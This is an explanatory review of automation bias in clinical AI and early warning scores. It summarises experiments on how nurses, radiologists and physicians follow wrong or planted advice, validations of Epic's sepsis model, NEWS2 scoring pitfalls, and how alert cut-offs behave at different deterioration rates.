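| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made participants more accurate overall, with or without the countdown. Participants with the countdown did not abandon correct answers more often than those without it, but when they did, their new answers were further from the truth. They also relied on the AI somewhat more.

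The comparison of errors rests on only 38 cases, and some of these may have had little to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure this variation. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a waiting room that keeps filling up. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that time pressure increases reliance on the AI, but it doesn't show that time pressure leads to more wrong decisions. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found less reliance under time pressure.

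### The score becomes an anchor

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. One way to measure how far a piece of advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a nurse puts a patient's risk at 10%, the software displays 30%, and the nurse settles on 20%, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the nurse ignores the software and 1 if the nurse adopts its figure.

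The reliance figures in the table come from a variant that always falls between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. A pathologist who went from 20% to 10% when the AI suggested 40% would get a reliance of 0.25, despite having moved away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also used a regression to estimate how much each source contributed to the final answer. The weights were 0.55 for the participant's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Under the countdown they were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

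If two estimates are independent and equally good, it is sensible to average them, so a weight near 0.5 is about right. People usually give too little weight to other people's advice, moving only about 30% of the way towards it. More worryingly, participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they had some ability to recognise bad advice, but they could not disregard it.

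The pathologists had at least made their own estimates beforehand. A nurse who reads an alert on the way to the bedside may never form an independent view to compare it with.

### Trust, confidence and experience

People tend to trust a system more after a run of correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, and the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply on those 12. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't separate the effect of that run from the effect of the wrong advice itself.

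The radiologists had good evidence that the system was better than it turned out to be. It was right 70% of the time in the later set, and a system with that accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time.

Hospital scores can build up the same kind of record through real accuracy. The ward score in the earlier example leaves 886 of 1,000 patients unflagged, and 882 of them will be fine. A nurse who learns from experience that unflagged patients are usually safe is right, but the other four will deteriorate without a warning. Staff get less practice at noticing such failures when they are rarer.

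Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, which found that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In the pathology experiment, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence also rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when participants used the AI. Confidence may have led people to accept the advice, or agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident. Either way, asking clinicians whether they are sure after they have seen the score is a poor safeguard.

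Researchers disagree about how experience affects automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts and beginners alike. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that studies of similar systems contradict one another on whether experts in a field show it at all. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a total of 0.18 between the least and the most experienced, although only two participants had less than five years in the field. In the mammography experiment, experience reduced the damage from wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

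Part of the confusion may come from mixing up clinical experience with experience of the technology. PSQH draws on Goddard and colleagues to suggest that clinicians rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but that familiarity with the technology can make them less vigilant. A nurse with 20 years on the wards and five years with the same alert system has both kinds of experience. Relying less on technology isn't always an improvement, because experienced clinicians may also underuse correct advice, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

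### How a protocol turns an alert into an order

In all of these experiments, one person sits in front of a screen and makes the decision. The sepsis alert in Nevada that called for fluids in a patient with failing kidneys worked differently. According to Scientific American, it appeared while the nurse, Adam Hart, was still listening to the ambulance report.

By the time Hart examined the patient, the charge nurse had already given an order based on the software's prediction, as the protocol required, so his clinical objection came across as defiance. A junior nurse might have given way sooner, and at night there might have been no doctor nearby to settle the dispute. The hospital declined to comment on the case, but its spokesperson said AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams.

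The charge nurse may not have had any particular faith in the software, since following the protocol was enough to produce the instruction.

A simpler score probably wouldn't have prevented the argument. Hart would have learned nothing new from a list of points showing that low blood pressure had contributed to the flag, because everyone already knew about the blood pressure. An exception in the protocol for patients with kidney failure would have been more useful. The NEWS2 thresholds mostly require someone to come and assess the patient, so a misleading total wastes time but leaves room for judgement. There is much less room for judgement when a protocol goes straight from a flag to a treatment. This is a single case, told mainly from one side, and it can't show how often such things happen.

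### Why overriding can cost more than agreeing

Accepting a recommendation often takes one click, whereas rejecting it may require a written reason. Limongi argues that requiring a justification for every disagreement penalises clinical judgement and teaches staff that agreeing is easier. Each justification adds only a minute, but that extra time always favours agreement.

Fear of blame may also lead clinicians to defer to a score. If a patient comes to harm, a nurse who followed the protocol can point to it, while a decision to override it looks like a personal one. Following the score does not fully protect the nurse, however. Limongi notes that professionals can still be held responsible because they "should have verified" the output, even where the hospital gave them no realistic way to do so.

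In a survey by the union National Nurses United, reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses at workplaces where automated systems predict outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. These nurses may still be able to act against a score, but the next person to open the record sees the software's score without the nurse's judgement. The union campaigns against what it sees as careless use of AI, so its respondents may not represent nurses in general.

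Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work untested tools into their routines without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They wrote their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy and research organisation critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite drawn from real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone with the authority to override the software that sets her shifts.

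The report is a useful record of nurses' complaints but weaker evidence of how common the problems are. Wells and Park cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article for the claim about responsibility, so the three accounts are not independent findings. Wells and Park also leave out long-standing points-based scores, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, because experts set the rules for those and no model learned them from data. That is reasonable for a report on AI, but it means the report can't show whether nurses feel freer to disagree with a simple score. It is plausible that fear of blame leads clinicians to follow advice they believe is wrong, but none of these sources measured this, and the evidence for it is mostly testimony.

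### How false alarms lead to dismissal

Most of the same ward score's alerts would be false, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong may investigate later alerts slowly or not at all. Limongi describes alert fatigue and automation bias as two aspects of the same problem. A clinician can dismiss alerts and still be reassured when there isn't one.

Vague alerts make the problem worse. In 2023, UC Davis Health, a California hospital system, tested a wearable sensor called BioButton on a cancer ward. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing wrong. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. An explanation might have helped, if only by letting nurses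 dismiss bad alerts faster.

For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues surveyed 239 nurses in early 2025 at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, which was gradually introducing AI tools, including colour-coded deterioration scores. The nurses rated how likely they would be to override an AI recommendation in eight scenarios. On a scale from 8 to 40, nurses with low alert fatigue averaged 9.4 and those with high alert fatigue averaged 18.9.

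Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it, statistically accounted for about a third of that association. The link through moral distress was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams. That fits the Nevada case, although the survey can't show which factor causes which.

Clej and colleagues classed 26.8% of the nurses as over-trusting, 41.0% as balanced and 32.2% as resistant, but these labels overstate what the survey measured. They formed the groups from six measures of strain and wellbeing, such as workload, sleep and alert fatigue, without using trust. They named the groups afterwards by comparing the members' attitudes to AI. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least strained and reported the weakest intention to override, but the survey did not test whether they accept wrong alerts. In one sample scenario, a score flags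 a stable patient as high-risk, and it is hard to say whether dismissing that alert would be a mistake without knowing what happened to the patient.

The survey also recorded nurses' intentions at a single point in time, without logs of actual overrides. Only about a fifth of the nurses had received any formal introduction to the tools, so some were probably expressing a general opinion of AI.

Nurses under a heavier mental load reported a stronger intention to override, although the theory of automation bias predicts that they would defer more. Ziadeh and Knoche describe experiments with other systems in which overloaded users either accepted whatever the system recommended or avoided using it, and nobody yet knows why they do one rather than the other. One plausible explanation is how often the system gives false alarms. A busy nurse takes whichever shortcut seems safe from past experience,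 accepting or dismissing the recommendation depending on whether the tool has usually been right.

### Nurses who want the tools and a say in them

Some nursing leaders are more hopeful about AI than the union or the AI Now Institute. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, calls early warning of sepsis one of the exciting uses. He gives the example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. Software can combine that trend with a nurse's notes and an old diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. NEWS2 would score those four readings 0, 1, 1 and 2, without counting the trend itself. So clinicians sometimes have good reason to defer to software, because it may be using information they don't have. For the same reason, they may struggle to tell when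 it is wrong.

Goettl worries that developers build tools for nurses without involving them, which can add to nurses' work without solving a problem they have. He wants any redesign of emergency triage to involve specialists in nursing software and a working triage nurse, because the triage nurse knows what happens when an alert arrives during an assessment.

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, is an example of that approach. A wound-care nurse there proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores, and now trains colleagues to use it. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who runs the system's digital programme, told Scientific American that many staff have adopted it, partly because of that nurse's enthusiasm. Involving nurses could well reduce disuse and catch bad protocols before they reach the ward. It is less clear whether it reduces over-reliance, since people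 may check a tool less carefully when a trusted colleague has recommended it.

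## What happens when the advice is wrong: experiments

In an experiment, researchers can ask people to judge patients with and without advice, and can choose cases in which the advice is wrong.

### Nurses and students judging intensive care patients

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran the experiment closest to hospital triage, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses for a simulation of remote patient monitoring. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

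Every case came with a display of the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the AI help that went with it:

- no help
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations highlighting the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

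Performance can be more than 100% worse because the percentage compares the change in participants' concern with the gap between their ratings of emergencies and other patients without AI. It is not a share of decisions. Suppose that without AI they would give an average emergency a 7 and an average stable patient a 3, a gap of 4 points. A loss of 100% is then a shift of 4 points in the wrong direction, which would give an emergency patient the 3 that a stable patient would normally get. A loss of 120% is a shift of 4.8 points, which would lower the emergency patient's rating to 2.2, while a gain of 60% would raise it from 7 to 9.4.

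Misleading predictions caused errors on easy patients as well as difficult ones. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, so in principle combining the two could have reduced errors. Instead, participants who saw a misleading prediction consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies and non-emergencies as emergencies. Morey and colleagues conclude from follow-up analyses that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. They also argue that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that laziness or a conscious decision to defer was not the cause. That is harder to establish from ratings, since someone who skims the chart and someone who misreads it can both give the patient a 3.

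Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone helped and hurt performance in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The prominence of the bar may be only part of the reason. A predicted risk more or less answers the question the participants had to answer, so they had less reason to work out what the data highlighted by the annotations meant.

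This is awkward for supporters of points-based scores, because a NEWS2 total is also a single prominent number next to a set of observations. But nobody in the experiment received such a score, and adding up points may engage people more than looking at highlighted data.

The losses were nearly twice as large as the gains, but the tool could still help on average. If every prediction were either at its best or at its worst, the gains would outweigh the losses on this scale as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were at their worst. Morey and colleagues reasonably object to judging a tool by its average, since slightly better ratings for several patients do not make up for one missed emergency.

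The main weakness is the sample, which included only 12 licensed nurses among 462 participants. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced ward staff would behave. Participants also only rated their concern, and a nurse who gives a patient a 4 when a 7 was right might still check on that patient.

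### Nurses and doctors judging wounds

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues analysed the answers of 133 nurses and 77 physicians in a German experiment. The participants looked at photographs of chronic wounds and judged whether the skin at the wound's edge was macerated (softened by too much moisture).

The participants first judged six photographs alone. They then judged six with a recommendation from an AI system, and three of those recommendations were wrong. The researchers told the participants about the recommendations but did not warn them that any might be wrong. Wound experts at two university hospitals had established the correct answers beforehand.

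On average, participants followed just under 40% of the wrong recommendations, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. The rate was 29% among those with a certificate in wound care and 46% among those without one. Participants who had done better on the first six photographs also accepted less wrong advice, while those who thought the system was more useful accepted more.

Not all of that 40% is automation bias. Nobody judged the same photographs without advice, and some participants would have got them wrong anyway.

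*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports on 223 physicians and nurses who each made six decisions, for a total of 1,338. The task and design match those of the earlier paper, so the two probably describe largely the same people and should not count as independent confirmation.

In the later paper, a correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 10. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, a nurse who gets 60% of decisions right despite wrong advice has odds of 1.5. Correct advice would raise those odds to 15, or about 94% right. Equivalently, the odds ratio for wrong advice compared with correct advice is 0.1.

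The participants' characteristics all mattered much less. The odds ratios for accuracy in general were 2.44 for doing well without AI, 1.89 for longer work experience and 1.40 for a relevant qualification. They don't show that experienced staff are better at resisting wrong advice, since those staff may simply be better at judging wounds.

The evidence on whether doctors resist wrong advice better than nurses is weak. In the first paper, the two groups accepted it at almost the same rate (38% and 39%), and a difference of nine percentage points appeared only after the researchers adjusted for training and other factors. In the second, neither profession nor trust in AI had a significant effect on accuracy.

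Kücking and colleagues describe the overall effect of introducing the AI as equivocal. This was to be expected, because a system that is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than chance. The result is good evidence of how far people follow advice, but it can't be used to judge whether real wound software is worth having.

### Doctors reading scans

Much of the earlier evidence comes from radiology. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with 27 radiologists. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

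| Radiologists | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

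These figures overstate the harm done by wrong advice because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, and nobody read the mammograms unaided. If radiologists working alone would have scored 60%, for example, about a third of the inexperienced group's gap would be the benefit of good advice. The researchers also chose the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced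 readers.

Experience seems to have protected readers completely against false alarms in this test, whereas it protected them only partly in the mammogram test. Each group made just 30 of these readings, so one cautious or credulous reader could have changed the result.

False alarms test for commission errors. For omission errors, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The sample was tiny and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers' situation resembles that of a ward nurse whose screen shows no alert. The readers saw the same images both times, and the missing prompt seems to have been enough to make them overlook cancers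 they could otherwise find.

In an experiment reported in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributing it to an AI system in some cases and to a human expert in others. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. Some of what these studies measure as automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure, which would also affect a nurse who phoned a colleague.

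### Doctors consulting a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues let doctors choose whether to look at the advice, which the experiments so far had displayed automatically. Their randomised trial, from the summer of 2025, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically.

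The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the chatbot's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, versus 76.1% for those given flawed advice. Three doctors who didn't know which advice each physician had received also marked a broader score for diagnostic reasoning. This averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

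Those averages dilute the effect, because both groups had error-free advice on three of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, physicians in the flawed-advice group got the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

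Random assignment makes this good evidence that the planted errors caused the drop. It can't show whether a chatbot with errors was worse than no chatbot, or whether the course helped, because everyone had access to a chatbot and had taken the course. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning display as a remedy, with moderate success.

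Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median reasoning score was 74% for those with conventional resources and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Rejecting correct suggestions is a form of disuse, and an experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice would miss it.

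### A simulation of novice nurses

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tries to work out how accurate AI advice has to be before nurses can use it safely. The main formula is simple:

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

Reliance here is the probability that the nurse follows the advice. If the advice is wrong 22% of the time, a nurse who always follows it is wrong 22% of the time, and one who follows it half the time is wrong 11% of the time.

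A second formula estimates the reliance:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

A is the accuracy of the AI, E is the nurse's years of experience divided by ten, and C is the complexity of the task from 0 to 1. For a novice on a highly complex task, E is 0 and C is 1. With an accuracy of 0.78, the calculation is:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.157 + 0.200 + 0.078 = 0.906

error = 0.906 × 0.22 = 0.199

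The novice makes the wrong decision about 20% of the time. The AI would need to be about 89% accurate to bring that below 10%. Ten years of experience would lower the error rate only to 17%, because in this model even an experienced nurse follows most of the advice on a complex task.

Tajima presents these thresholds as illustrations, and hospitals should not use them as standards. The first two numbers in the reliance formula come from experiments in which 3,502 lay people recruited online used software to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see each other again. Tajima chose the other four numbers on theoretical grounds. Tajima partly justifies the experience term with the odds ratio of 1.89 from the wound experiment. Tajima interprets this ratio as resistance to wrong advice, but Kücking and colleagues report it for accuracy in general.

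The speed-dating studies also measured reliance mainly by how often a person's final answer agreed with the software. On a yes-or-no question, someone who ignored the software could still agree with it about half the time. In one experiment, people agreed with the software 64% of the time when it was designed to be right 50% of the time, and much of that agreement may have been coincidence.

In the wound experiment, even participants without a wound-care certificate accepted only 46% of the wrong recommendations, which suggests that nurses follow wrong advice less readily than right advice. The model also uses the same reliance rate, 0.906, for both. Using 0.46 instead halves the predicted error, from 20% to 10%.

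The most serious omission is the harm from rejecting good advice. In the main formula, a nurse who overrides the AI is always right, so a nurse who ignored it altogether would never make a mistake and no software could possibly help. Tajima recognises this and adds a version that includes the nurse's own accuracy:

error = reliance × (1 − AI's accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's accuracy)

For the same novice, task and AI, it gives these results:

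| Nurse's own accuracy | Errors without AI | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 21% |
| 80% | 20% | 22% |
| 70% | 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% |

An AI that is right 78% of the time helps nurses who are less accurate than it is and harms those who are more accurate, however much they rely on it, as long as they rely on it at all. For a novice who would get 60% of these decisions right alone, refusing to use the AI would be more dangerous than using it.

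The AI's accuracy is the dividing line because the nurse in this version cannot tell good advice from bad. Tajima also describes a variant in which nurses catch some of the wrong recommendations. A hospital would most need to know how many they catch, and finding out requires an experiment with nurses.

### Planted errors and real error rates

The advice was wrong for half of the recommendations in the wound experiment, half of the cases for one group of doctors in the chatbot trial, and 30% of the main set of mammograms. Such high rates let researchers observe many errors in a short session, but they exaggerate the harm an accurate system would do.

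The inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time after a right suggestion and 19.8% after a wrong one. With 30% of suggestions wrong, they averaged about 62%. If only 5% were wrong and they reacted to each in the same way, they would average about 77%. Their reactions might differ, though, because people who meet an error every few minutes can become suspicious, while people who meet one a month may stop looking. Each error could therefore do more damage in practice than in the laboratory.

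Breast screening shows that AI support can help readers even if they are susceptible to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. If readers had missed more cases with AI, more cancers would have been found between screening rounds, but these were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 with AI, compared with 1.76).

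Ward scores have a very different pattern of errors from the advice in any of these experiments. In the invented ward example, 86% of the alerts were false, but the score was wrong about less than 0.5% of the patients it did not flag. A planted error rate of 30% or 50% is therefore too low to represent the alerts and far too high to represent the unflagged patients. Nurses may well be more sceptical of the alerts than these participants were of their advice, and less watchful for the rare patient the score misses.

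The participants also worked only from screens and written cases. They could not repeat a measurement or go and look at the patient, which is how Adam Hart saw the dialysis catheter in Nevada. That probably made wrong advice harder to detect than at the bedside. On the other hand, they had no other patients waiting and no charge nurse telling them to follow the protocol.

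## How a sound score is misapplied: wrong patients, inputs, thresholds and meanings

In most of the experiments above, clinicians made mistakes because the advice was wrong. Mistakes can also happen when a hospital misapplies a correctly calculated score.

### A score moves to new patients

Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which is a simple form of model, but it was proprietary.

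In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

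New patients explain only part of that gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and ignored alerts that came after treatment had begun. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

A later comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, is better evidence that how well a model works depends on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems, which would make the model least reliable where staff had most use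 for it.

The figure of 0.63 no longer applies to hospitals that have upgraded. In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from gradient-boosted trees, that a hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had retrained the new one.

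| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, although it is much harder to follow. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the trees and how much from local training. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

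A score can perform well overall but poorly for the patients a nurse looks after. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and found an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. Two thirds of those were people the emergency department sent home, who very rarely had sepsis and are fairly easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

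Some evidence suggests that version 2 helps patients anyway. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a before-and-after study of one health system, reports that 1.21% of inpatients died once clinicians could see the scores, compared with an expected 1.82%. The expected figure came from models trained on earlier patients, so other changes at the hospital could account for some of the difference.

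Points-based scores can also fail on new kinds of patients. In *Early warning scores to detect deterioration in COVID-19 inpatients*, England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch describes a referral it received during the pandemic about the difficulty of spotting deterioration in COVID-19 patients on general wards. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *National Intelligence Report*, the referral concerned over-reliance on the scores at a number of NHS trusts. The Royal College of Physicians responded that staff should treat any increase in a patient's need for oxygen as a sign of deterioration, because the score might not rise much.

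NEWS2 adds 2 points if a patient is on oxygen, however much they need. Someone with a saturation of 94% on two litres a minute gets 3 points, 2 for being on oxygen and 1 for the saturation. If that person later needs 15 litres a minute to stay at 94%, they still get 3 points for these two measures.

Anyone could have read the rising oxygen need off the chart, but only a nurse who knew that it is the main danger sign in this disease would have been alarmed. A nurse in Michigan would not have spotted the problem with the Epic model even from a full list of its weights, because weights that suit a hospital badly can still look sensible.

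### The wrong observations go in

On 10 January 2025, paramedics in south Wales went to see Della Calvey, 78, who had collapsed at home. She had a urinary infection that antibiotics had not cleared, and she had become confused and was barely eating. Her NEWS total was 5. A paramedic and staff at the local health board agreed it was safe to reduce the score to 3 because she had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that often lowers oxygen levels.

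A score of 5 would have required admission to an acute hospital. Calvey instead stayed at home, persuaded that she should consult her GP, and died of sepsis six days later. The coroner's report, *Della Calvey* (Saunders, 2026), says that nobody knew her normal oxygen saturation and that a chest infection might have raised the score. The inquest concluded that she should have gone to hospital, but could not establish that this would probably have saved her.

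Evidence at the inquest indicated that staff quite often lowered the scores of people with COPD without knowing their usual saturation, and a clinical lead responsible for training supported the practice. Saunders said it was unsafe to do this for everyone with COPD.

NEWS2 does let staff score some of these patients, those who retain carbon dioxide, on a second oxygen scale. Doctors aim for a saturation of only 88% to 92% in these patients, and *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* explains that critics feared the original score would prompt staff to give them too much oxygen. A saturation of 92% on ordinary air scores 2 points on scale 1 and none on scale 2. Using the wrong scale can therefore make a stable patient who retains carbon dioxide look ill, or an ill patient who doesn't retain it look stable.

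The chart, in a copy published by the General Medical Council (2023), prints the scales next to each other, with an instruction to use scale 2 only under the direction of a qualified clinician. The Welsh Ambulance Service NHS Trust (2026) told the coroner that it would not support routine downgrading of scores, but also that people with COPD are at risk of retaining carbon dioxide and that using scale 2 for patients at risk is not downgrading. That is looser than the college's rule, which reserves scale 2 for confirmed cases. The trust also said that its electronic record calculates NEWS automatically, which prevents arithmetic errors, but arithmetic was not the problem in this case.

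Some research supported the paramedic's reasoning. *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* describes a study of 2,600 emergency patients with COPD in which the score performed best when every patient was scored on scale 2, whether or not they retained carbon dioxide. In a similar study of 942 patients, the original score did reasonably well. In a third study, the group behind the original NEWS found no support for a separate scale, but had to guess from diagnosis codes which patients retained carbon dioxide. These studies measured how well the score ranks patients by risk. They offer little support for taking points off one confused patient who has an infection and no known baseline.

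Missing and old observations cause errors that are harder to notice. When Mass General Brigham set up Epic's model, any blank entry for oxygen delivery counted as room air. If a nurse hadn't yet recorded that a patient was on oxygen, the patient would appear to be breathing without it. On a NEWS2 chart, the same assumption would lower the score by 2 points.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left out those early scores on the developer's advice. As a result, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, had no usable score before sepsis set in. An unflagged patient at that stage has no usable score yet, which is easy to mistake for a low-risk score.

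Scores can also look more up to date than they are. Software that recalculates every 15 minutes will produce 16 scores in four hours, but if nurses measure vital signs only every four hours, all 16 may use the same breathing rate.

Seeing the calculation helps more with bad inputs than with any other kind of misapplication. A nurse with the chart can spot an empty box, an old reading or the wrong oxygen scale. But understanding a score can also help people find reasons to discount it. In the Calvey case, the staff knew how the score worked and so could decide which points to discount.

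### The cut-off is in the wrong place

The ward score in the first section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of patients deteriorated. Suppose a hospital introduces it with the same cut-off on a ward where 10% of patients deteriorate.

| Out of 1,000 patients | 2% deteriorate | 10% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deteriorate | 16 | 80 |
| Flagged, but stay well | 98 | 90 |
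| **Share of flagged patients who deteriorate** | **14%** | **47%** |
| Not flagged, but deteriorate | 4 | 20 |
| Not flagged, and stay well | 882 | 810 |
| **Share of unflagged patients who deteriorate** | **0.5%** | **2.4%** |

Almost half the alerts on the second ward are correct, so calling a critical care team for each one would be much easier to justify there.

The lack of an alert, by contrast, is less reassuring on the second ward, where about one unflagged patient in 40 deteriorates, compared with one in 220 on the first. A nurse who moves from the first ward to the second and still relaxes when the score is low will be wrong about five times as often. The second ward probably needs a lower cut-off, or more frequent checks on the patients below it.

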